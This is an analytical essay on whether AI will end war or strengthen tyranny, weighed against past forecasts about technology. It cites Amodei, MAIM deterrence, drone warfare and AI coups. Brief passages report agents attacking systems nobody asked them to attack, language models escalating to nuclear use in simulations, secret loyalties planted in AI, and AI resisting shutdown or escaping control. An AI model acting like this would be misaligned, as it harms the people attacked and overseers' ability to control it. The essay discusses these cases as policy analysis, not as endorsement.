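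Modest pessimists have a much better record. Evgeny Morozov was right that dictators would use the internet for surveillance and propaganda, and others were right that bombers would attack cities. A modest pessimist would also have been right about the three reversals in the table. People who expected a technology to make war deadlier or rulers stronger seem to have been right about as often as people who expected modest benefits, and more often than those who expected the end of war or of the world.

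The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein predicted that humanity would not die out and that war would not end, according to *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022). Karnofsky had commissioned a study of predictions that Heinlein, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke made outside their fiction, usually 30 or more years ahead. Asimov and Clarke got about half right. Heinlein got only about 35 percent right, and many of his correct predictions were that something would stay the same or prove impossible.

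### What research on long-range forecasting adds

Studies of other old forecasts suggest that people predict machines better than they predict what machines will do to society. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and those about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Experts did little or no better than other people. *Futurism's Track Record* also concludes that futurists were fairly good at judging what was feasible but showed little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. Its conclusion is based on one person's impressions from reading many old predictions, rather than a count.

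Forecasts of military technology can be fairly accurate when they leave politics out. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examined 81 predictions about the weapons and equipment of 2020, taken from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Predictions about sensors, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about guns, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had found a similar gap in a hundred forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. Fewer than half were good and timely, but about 80 percent of those on computers and communications were correct.

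A score of 0.76 sounds much better than the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found for technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, probably mainly because the tests were so different. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year, which for a 20-year forecast means within six years either way. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed by 2020. They also removed the forecasters' hedges and did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted. Most relevant here, they deliberately left out how wars would start and who would win, arguing that technology and politics "deserve to be forecasted separately". Ivan Bloch's record supports separating them, since he was largely right about trenches but wrong about governments.

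Government forecasters have had mixed results with politics. In 2004 the US National Intelligence Council published a report on the world of 2020, and Defense One (2020) judged that it got plenty wrong but a lot at least partly right. A later report in the same series expected energy scarcity to drive geopolitics. New drilling methods overturned that forecast within about four years. The next report predicted that the United States would become energy independent, as the Washington Examiner's *The World of 2030* points out.

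The best evidence on 25-year political forecasts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier work found that experts struggled to beat simple base rates even over a few years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, revisited forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters had about a minute for each country. Both groups estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change.

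Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent gets 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. The specialists even beat a formula that was given in advance the actual rate of such changes over the whole period. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), though both groups beat the formula. Accuracy also declined with time more than twice as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

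So some long-range political forecasting is possible, but the conditions were favorable. The questions were about things that change slowly and for fairly well-understood reasons, and the paper calls them "easy questions in a placid period of history". A country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and it leaves signs that a specialist can look for. Nobody knows what signs would come before the end of war, because war has never ended.

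Recent work also suggests that simple methods are hard to beat. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) finds that basic statistical models give reasonably reliable ranges for economic variables 10 and 25 years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, both subject experts and "superforecasters" with excellent records, about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on the 38 questions resolved by 2025, individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

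The participants made some large mistakes in both directions. Superforecasters gave AI systems a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave them 8.6 percent, but the systems did reach it. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Predicting no change would have been right about hydrogen but badly wrong about mathematics. Such predictions seem to work best for things that have long been stable, and war and autocracy have existed longer than almost anything else people forecast.

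In the same tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 questions about the next few years had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so it did not show whose long-term estimates were right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that specialists were more worried than superforecasters, above all about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), forecasts of AI that can do most human work lack even a short-term record to compare, because too few have come due.

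People who predict that nothing will change also score well until something changes. In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, proliferation specialists in 1997 put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if someone had, even though their knowledge and reasoning would have been the same.

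## What is now claimed about AI, war and tyranny?

Prominent people in AI rarely promise that it will abolish war or dictatorship. No leading AI executive seems to have made a forecast in 2025 or 2026 as unqualified as Guglielmo Marconi's about wireless or Ronald Reagan's about the microchip. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, probably came closest when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could "usher in a renaissance of democracy and freedom". In the same sentence, he gave a timeframe of five to ten years for curing most major diseases, but none for the renaissance.

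Other hopeful claims are narrower and don't predict an end to war. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in 2025 that AI could lead to cheap fusion energy, which would make fresh water plentiful and give countries less reason to compete for it. This is another version of the abundance argument. Alex Karp and Nicholas Zamiska of the software company Palantir argued in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that AI weapons will replace atomic weapons as the main deterrent.

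### Amodei's path to an "eternal 1991"

The most detailed hopeful account is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what he calls powerful AI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He expects such a system to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature. But he sees "no strong reason to believe" that it will favor democracy and peace in the same way, because both sides of a conflict can use it and better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats.

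Amodei bases this caution partly on earlier disappointments. People around 1900 thought they had put war behind them. Francis Fukuyama wrote of a final triumph of liberal democracy, which has not arrived. American policymakers believed trade would make China freer, and many people thought the internet would favor democracy. Amodei had therefore already lowered his forecast to account for some of the failures in the record of past predictions.

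He does describe a way it could go well, which he calls an "entente strategy".

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and keeping advanced chips and the machines that make them from its adversaries.
2. It uses AI to become militarily superior, and offers the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy.
3. More and more countries join, until even the most hostile governments do better by accepting the offer than by competing.
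4. The democracies then supply people everywhere with information and AI services that autocracies cannot block.
5. Citizens use these to see through their rulers and organize against them.

The result could be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell. Amodei says this would be very difficult and that victory is not assured. If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance of working after the earlier ones had worked, the chance of all five working would be 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 59 percent.

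The last two steps depend on Bill Clinton's argument about the internet, with the added condition that rulers can't censor the new channels. Amodei imagines everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. An assistant that good might persuade people who would never look for foreign news, and that lack of interest was the problem in the experiment with Beijing students. But a government that can shut down its phone network can also cut off the assistant, unless the assistant runs on the phone itself.

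Amodei compares the second step to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The program won goodwill and helped lead to international inspections. But India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States.

The plan may be riskiest before the coalition is secure, because rivals would know years ahead that a large shift in power was planned, and they might act first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Bauschard also asks how a small lead in the best models would turn into military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too.

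### What Amodei has written since

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to the earlier essay. It discusses what could go wrong and makes more specific proposals than the first essay did. Amodei argues that democracies should not sell chips, chip-making tools or datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party. He thinks they should use AI to defend themselves, but not in ways that would make them resemble the autocracies they oppose, which rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He also wants an international taboo against the worst uses of AI for repression, and suggests treating them as crimes against humanity.

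In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed making the coalition more like a treaty organization. Members would share chips, defend one another, and reject AI-powered repression as a condition of joining. Ideally, he writes, the whole world would eventually join. Within the United States, he would ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans and stop the government from buying personal data in bulk to analyze. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

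By September Amodei thought AI companies should slow down, partly because AI was increasingly building its own successors and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The essay proposes three steps: placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating among democracies, and attempting to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". In 2024 he had wanted the coalition to build quickly. Slowing down conflicts less with that aim if the coalition has a large lead, but coordinating with authoritarian governments also requires a way to check that they are complying, and disagreement over inspections helped defeat the Baruch Plan in 1946. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. That condition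 is so broad that the forecast would be hard to prove wrong, whatever happens.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has set a target that is easier to check. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds that year. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and democracies write the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese companies have caught up and the best models "enable automated repression at scale". *2028* says that action now might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In May it put the American lead at several months or more, and called such estimates uncertain. A lead over China is only a means to the peace and freedom that are supposed to follow.

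Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that these policies would hold back, so its support for the policies is weak evidence that they would work. Amodei's admission that AI companies are themselves a danger deserves more weight, because it doesn't help him sell Anthropic's products.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang start from the danger of one country taking such a lead. A state that built and controlled AI far more capable than people at nearly everything could dominate the others. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Either way, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on datacenters. Since every government knows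 this, all should be deterred from trying to dominate the others. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it could be stable if governments take care to maintain it.

Nuclear deterrence, as Bernard Brodie described it, relies on a threat to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM countries threaten a rival for becoming stronger. Carrying out the MAIM threat would mean a preventive attack, and the nuclear record on such attacks is mixed. The United States did not bomb the Soviet program in the 1940s. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting a war, but Iraq then put more effort into a secret program.

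An invented example shows when the threat of sabotage would be believable. Suppose a government would lose 50 if its rival achieved dominance. Sabotage would halve the chance of that, but it has a 10 percent chance of starting a war in which the government would lose 100, an expected loss of 10. If the rival's project has a 20 percent chance of succeeding, sabotage reduces the expected loss from the rival's dominance by only 5, so the government won't do it. Sabotage becomes worthwhile only when the project is more than 40 percent likely to succeed. The threat would therefore not be very believable until late in the race, and the two governments might disagree about how late it was, because nobody knows what an AI project looks like shortly before it succeeds, whereas missiles in flight are fairly easy to recognize.

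Several critics have attacked the idea. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. One of the three later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Wildeford also argues against the idea in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

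*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising because it would slow both sides. But it warns that sabotage could escalate into war, and that deterrence would probably only delay progress in AI. If companies protect their projects well against hacking and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would be very unstable. Better security against thieves and terrorists would therefore make this kind of deterrence more dangerous.

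Experts also disagree about whether racing is dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could stabilize relations between the powers. But Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory and found, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, that a race would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of AI, and would undermine liberal democracy.

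AI might also weaken existing deterrence. Amodei worries that powerful AI could find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. RAND (2020) describes workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040, one of the few dates given in this debate. Their conclusion was that rivals' beliefs about AI's capabilities matter at least as much as the capabilities themselves. A country that wrongly thinks its submarines can be found may feel pressure to fire first.

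### Fewer deaths in war

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known claim that AI will make wars milder. In a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, he listed conflict resolution among the many things that intelligence improves and predicted that AI would greatly reduce death rates in war. He argued that commanders make terrible decisions under pressure and with little information, and that AI advisers would help them make better ones, "minimizing risk, error, and unnecessary bloodshed" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

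This is a weak claim about deaths, with no deadline, and its mechanism differs from the five older ones. Better information can prevent some deaths, such as those of civilians whom an army would otherwise mistake for soldiers. But commanders are often trying to kill people, and advice that helps them do it will raise the number of deaths. If both armies get better advice, the war could end sooner, or the armies could just kill each other more efficiently.

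a16z's *American Dynamism* makes a related moral argument that a democracy which values its soldiers' lives should send machines in their place. Richard Gatling hoped for something similar. The argument counts only the lives of one's own side, and a government that risks fewer of its own people also has less reason to avoid a war.

The wars of 2025 and 2026 do not show the fall in deaths that Andreessen predicted. By Uppsala's count, organized violence killed more people in 2025 than in 2024. AI probably had little to do with most of those deaths, and nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

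Ukraine has been the main testing ground. Roman Kostenko, who chairs a defense committee in Ukraine's parliament, told the *New York Times* in early 2025 that drones caused about 70 percent of casualties on both sides. People still flew most of these drones, though software helped some of them navigate or track a target. In January 2026, Amodei described them as not yet fully autonomous. Drones have helped a smaller country hold off a larger one, but they have also made it deadly to move anywhere near the front, which has contributed to a stalemate of the kind Ivan Bloch predicted.

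The Israeli army used AI to help select targets in Gaza. *+972 Magazine* reported in April 2024 that one system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army replied that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts verified every target. If the report is right, the main effect was to produce more targets than people could properly examine, which is nearly the opposite of what Andreessen described. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2026 that American forces were using Claude, Anthropic's model, to help identify and rank targets in Iran. It is not yet clear whether this reduced or increased the number of deaths.

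There is also some experimental evidence about AI advisers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to build up arms and escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models were far weaker than current ones, and a simulation with no real victims is a poor guide to war. Still, the study does not support the assumption that an AI adviser will be calmer than a general.

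### AI in the hands of rulers

The claims that AI will help despots are more numerous and more specific. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists four tools.

- Armed drones could defeat other armies and follow citizens around.
- Surveillance systems could read all of a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government.
- Personal AI companions could shape people's opinions over years.
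- An AI strategist, a "virtual Bismarck", could advise a ruler on how to use the other three.

Anthropic adds that such systems could replace the human enforcers that repression has always depended on. Amodei fears that even a balance between AI powers might leave each free to repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, then about other undemocratic countries with large datacenters, and then about AI companies. Others would rank these threats differently. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes him as nationalist for treating China as an existential threat. The Decoder points out that his products could strengthen autocracy in the US, because Anthropic supplies Claude through Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants.

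The legal scholar Simon Chesterman thinks the most important shift in power is from governments to companies. He notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked in 2022. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, though he says they lack its army. Governments can also exert power over companies. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

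The best evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues combined 9,267 reports of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and more cameras to go with it in the quarter after unrest in their area.

It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, since people are more likely to protest on a fine day than in pouring rain. Suppose a region with few cameras has five protests in a rainy month and ten in a fine one, while a similar region with many cameras has five and seven. The cameras have probably discouraged some of the people whom the fine weather would have brought out. In the real data, good weather also increased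 unrest less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

Firms that won a contract also produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, including products for private customers. Here political control helped innovation, the opposite of what Clinton expected.

The study's counts of unrest come from news reports, which miss whatever censors suppress. The places that bought facial recognition may also have improved their policing in other ways at the same time. And fewer local protests do not prove that the government would otherwise have been in danger. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same researchers, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition technology from China, especially in years of unrest. These imports coincided with declines in the quality of the importing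 countries' institutions, but a government that is becoming more repressive would buy such equipment anyway.

Evidence on propaganda is less one-sided. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with chatbots about political issues. The most persuasive chatbots filled their replies with factual claims, but those claims were less accurate than other chatbots' claims. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced Americans' belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20 percent for at least two months. As with German radio, which way the chatbots move people's beliefs depends on who runs them.

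### AI as a mediator

Amodei also hopes that AI could help citizens find common ground, though when he wrote this in October 2024 he could point only to some early projects. The same month, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a large test in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement through fair and reasoned discussion.

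Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An AI system drafted several statements that each group might accept and chose the best by predicting how each member would rank them. Members criticized the winning draft, and the system revised it. The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Groups were less divided after the process, including in a trial with a sample chosen to resemble the British population.

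The human mediators were ordinary participants, so 56 percent is a modest advantage over amateurs. The questions were also ones that Britons can disagree about without fearing each other.

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a later project that tried similar methods during a real war. About 138 people took part from April to July 2024. The process produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and each statement had the support of at least 84 percent of the participants on each side. That is impressive in the middle of a war, but all the participants already worked for peace, and the people who most needed to agree, those in governments and armed groups, took no part.

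The case for AI mediation is a new version of the contact argument. It is stronger than the case for the telegraph because AI mediation helps people state what they could accept, while the telegraph only sped up their messages. AI mediation may prevent some conflicts that come from misunderstanding. It can't by itself make a rival's promise believable, but a mediator that both sides trusted might help them design inspections that would.

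### Deadlines and outcomes

| Claim | Strength | Mechanism | Deadline | Outcome to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could bring a renaissance of democracy (Amodei) | Weak | Power to subjects | None | Number of democracies |
| A coalition's lead could bring an "eternal 1991" (Amodei) | Conditional | Superior force, power to subjects | None | Whether the coalition forms, then number of autocracies |
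| With a long lead, democracies will set the rules for AI (Anthropic) | Conditional | Superior force | 2028 | The lead in months; the rules are harder to judge |
| Fear of sabotage will stop a grab for dominance (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Conditional | Terrible weapons | None | Whether a state tries, and whether rivals attack |
| AI advisers will reduce deaths in war (Andreessen) | Weak | Better decisions | None | Deaths compared with similar wars |
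| Cheap energy will reduce competition for water (Hassabis) | Weak | Abundance | None | Disputes over water |
| AI will make autocrats harder to remove (Amodei) | Opposite | Power to rulers | None | How often autocracies fall |
| AI is moving power from governments to companies (Chesterman) | Other | Control of technology | None | No agreed measure |
| AI can help opponents find common ground (Tessler and colleagues) | Weak | Contact | None | Agreements that last |

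Anthropic's claim is the only one in the table with a date. Anthropic also expected powerful AI itself to arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Several of the other claims depend on that arrival, so their proponents can reasonably say that it is too early to judge them.

Researchers already count many of these outcomes. V-Dem, for example, put the number of autocracies at the end of 2025 at between 84 and 105. Someone who expects AI to favor democracy could predict fewer than 80 by 2035, and someone who expects the opposite could predict more than 110. Either result would be outside the present margin of error, but showing that AI caused it would take separate evidence.

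## Does the past record apply to AI?

The failed predictions of Guglielmo Marconi and Ronald Reagan count against today's hopes for AI only if AI resembles the wireless and the microchip in ways that matter to war and government. People disagree about whether it does, partly because they compare AI with different things, and each comparison leads to a different forecast.

### What AI might resemble

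People who think of AI mainly as chatbots compare it with print, radio and the internet. Of the fourteen earlier claims with a clear enough outcome to count, six were about communication tools, and two of those were partly true. Laplace's formula gives a 38 percent chance that a new communication tool will help at least a little. In both partly true cases, the tool helped people against their rulers rather than preventing wars.

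Others group AI with weapons. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) compares the AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and calls for "a new détente based on AI arms control". The other eight claims were about guns, aircraft and the atomic bomb. Two were partly true, which gives 30 percent, and two more had the opposite of the predicted effect. There are too few cases for the difference between 38 and 30 percent to be meaningful. The choice of group matters more for what kind of success to expect, because the most important success among weapons was caution between nuclear powers, which did little for anyone else.

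A third group compares AI with general-purpose technologies, which almost every industry can use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not mean unimportant. Hardly anyone predicted that electricity itself would end war, so the record of these technologies doesn't show how often such predictions come true. It does suggest that change will be slow. Sarma and colleagues note that electricity produced no measurable productivity gains for decades. The record also suggests that AI could eventually have very large effects on war, since steam power and factories made it possible to supply armies of millions.

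Finally, AI may be unlike any earlier technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that it might change "what it means to be human" more than any previous technology. If so, people can't use the record of past inventions to forecast its effects, and have to rely on arguments or look for comparisons outside technology. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), an article from the think tank ITIF, accepts that the past would be less reassuring if AI were unique, but denies that it is. It also cites two centuries without "societal instability" as reassurance, which is hard to reconcile with two world wars and several revolutions.

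The choice of reference class can change a forecast by a factor of more than a thousand. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for the risk that AI far more capable than people will cause human extinction. One was the share of species that died out after a more intelligent species arrived, which averaged 6.7 percent. Another was the estimated risk from other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids and biological weapons, which averaged 0.005 percent. The estimated chance that a major invention would transform society also varied widely, from about 1 to 18 percent, depending on which inventions counted as major.

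### Why no rule settles the choice

Similarity to AI can't be the only test for choosing a class, because a narrower class has fewer members, and the class that fits AI perfectly contains only AI, which has no finished record. A broader class has plenty of cases, but most of them are less like AI. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that philosophers usually treat the choice of class as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. He argues that the other main theories of probability have versions of the same problem, so switching to degrees of belief does not avoid it.

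Forecasters therefore use several reference classes at once. Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on predicting how well a film will do. A forecaster could compare it with the director's earlier films or with other films of the same genre, and there is no single right choice. Kahneman advised looking at more than one class and thinking harder if they disagree, an approach he credited to the planning expert Bent Flyvbjerg. *Multitudinous outside views*, by a superforecaster, recommends much the same for AI.

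Critics call the resulting arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering with the comparison it prefers. Freitas-Groff replies that the arguments at least show which comparisons someone has to rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. The records of communication tools, weapons and general-purpose technologies suggest different effects of AI on war, but none of these technologies has abolished it. Anyone who thinks AI probably will abolish war therefore has to argue that AI is unlike all of them.

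The difference also has to be relevant, meaning that it would remove one of the reasons why earlier inventions failed to end war or autocracy, such as promises that nobody can enforce, or the ability of rulers to use the same tools as their subjects. AI is the first invention that can write a sonnet, for example, but that ability doesn't remove any of those reasons.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

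Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and the Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because some soldiers would not obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this limit by doing the work of the soldiers, police and officials whose cooperation a coup now requires.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to take power. A head of state could fill the armed forces with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law. Developers could hide a secret loyalty in systems that armies and ministries then adopt. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan the takeover and develop weapons. The first danger is familiar, though AI would leave fewer people who could refuse orders. The second has little precedent,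 because nobody could secretly train a whole human army to obey a stranger.

A ruler would need to automate only part of the army. Suppose a ruler orders 20 units to fire on a crowd and needs 15 to obey. If each unit independently has a 70 percent chance of obeying, the chance that at least 15 obey is 42 percent. If machines that always obey replace ten of the units, only five of the other ten have to obey, and the chance rises to 95 percent. Real soldiers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. But soldiers who see that the machines will fire anyway may decide that refusing is pointless.

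*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on anyone plotting to seize power. Governments also depend on their people for taxes. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could fund themselves from those systems, much as some oil states do from oil, and would have less reason to listen to voters. Competition with other states and the lower cost of automated officials would push governments in this direction one office at a time. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remains one, so a government's existing institutions affect what it does with such income.

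George Orwell's similar argument about tanks and bombers failed partly because those weapons still needed crews, who could refuse. AI could remove the need for crews, so the failure of his argument is a poor guide to this case. Surveillance already needs fewer people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of watching a population, and applies the point to democracies too, since American police departments have used software to predict crime.

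*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI agents could break the law or undermine the regime, and a government couldn't deter them with punishment or win their loyalty. Automation would also leave many citizens unemployed and resentful, which is dangerous for a regime that justifies itself by economic growth. The point about loyalty is only partly convincing, because a machine that reliably follows orders doesn't need to be loyal, though a ruler can't easily check that it is reliable. Most dictators who lose power by force lose it to insiders, and engineers might be the most dangerous insiders in an automated state.

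On balance this difference points away from freedom and, because machines spare a government's own soldiers, somewhat toward war as well.

### Checking that promises are kept

The best argument that AI could bring peace is that it could help rivals check whether the other side is keeping an agreement. Rivals often fight because neither can trust the other to do so. AI could search satellite images for hidden factories or examine records of how datacenters use their chips. This would make rivals' messages easier to believe, whereas the telegraph only made them faster.

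The spy satellite is an encouraging precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, partly because each could count the other's from orbit. But both countries went on adding warheads to their existing missiles, and wars continued elsewhere.

But governments often don't want inspections. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this "a political choice". Better technology does little when a government has already decided not to use what exists. According to an article in War on the Rocks, anything that gives a rival more assurance may also reveal valuable secrets. AI that is better at spotting violations is also better at extracting other information from what inspectors see. When President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers photograph each other's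 territory from the air, the Soviets rejected the idea as spying.

The speed of a secret weapons project also matters. Suppose inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering the project, and AI doubles that to 20 percent. If the project needs a year to give its owner a decisive advantage, the chance of catching it in time rises from 72 to 93 percent. If it needs three months, the chance rises from 27 to 49 percent. So if AI also cut the time needed from a year to three months, the chance of catching the project would fall from 72 to 49 percent, and the world could be less safe despite better inspection.

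More unusually, governments could hand some decisions to programs that their rivals have examined, which would make a promise to retaliate, or not to attack, easier to believe. This would work only if a government could not secretly replace the program afterward, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

Orville Wright hoped that scouting from the air would prevent war, but it didn't. Inspection could do more than scouting because it could help governments make agreements, but somebody would still have to punish a government caught cheating. Of the four differences, this one most clearly favors peace.

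### A lead that nobody can match

One country's AI might become so superior that no other country could resist it. Whether this is plausible depends on how fast AI improves once it reaches human level at important mental tasks, which Sarma and colleagues call takeoff. Suppose one country is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, its systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If AI researchers speed up the work so much that capability doubles every month, its systems are 64 times as capable.

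Others expect shortages of hardware or data to slow progress, however much AI contributes to research. Leading in AI research may also not make a country more powerful than its rivals. Sarma and colleagues cite Jeffrey Ding's finding that in earlier technological revolutions, the countries that gained most were those that spread a technology throughout their economies, rather than those that pioneered it.

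An overwhelming lead could end war between states even if they still distrusted each other, because one power could forbid it. Bertrand Russell considered such an outcome in 1945. But the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not impose peace on the world, or even keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. In the late nineteenth century, several European countries used their huge advantage in weapons over African armies to conquer most of the continent. A large lead has made some wars safer for the stronger side to start. Such a lead would also give rivals a reason to attack while they still could.

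Whether the result was freedom would depend on which country held the lead and on who within that country controlled the system. A democracy might not remain one if its president or leading AI company had sole control of such a system.

### Machines with plans of their own

An airplane does nothing until someone flies it, whereas AI agents can already carry out long tasks on their own, and future ones might pursue aims that no government gave them. The closest earlier argument is probably the historian A. J. P. Taylor's, that railway timetables took the decision for war away from ministers in 1914. But army staffs had written those timetables, and the Tsar did cancel general mobilization for a day. The record of inventions is no useful guide to a machine that could object to being stopped.

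An AI might make wiser decisions than a frightened or vain minister, as some people hope, and better estimates of who would win could prevent some wars. But in Fearon's model, even rational governments can go to war over a shift in power. Replacing the ministers of 1914 with perfectly rational decision-makers would not have stopped Germany from worrying about Russia's growth.

If AI systems escaped everyone's control, no government would be in charge, so forecasts about democracies and autocracies would become irrelevant. AI's ability to plan independently gives no reliable reason to expect peace or freedom, and of the ways AI differs from past inventions, it is the one we can learn least about from them.

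### Institutions may set the pace

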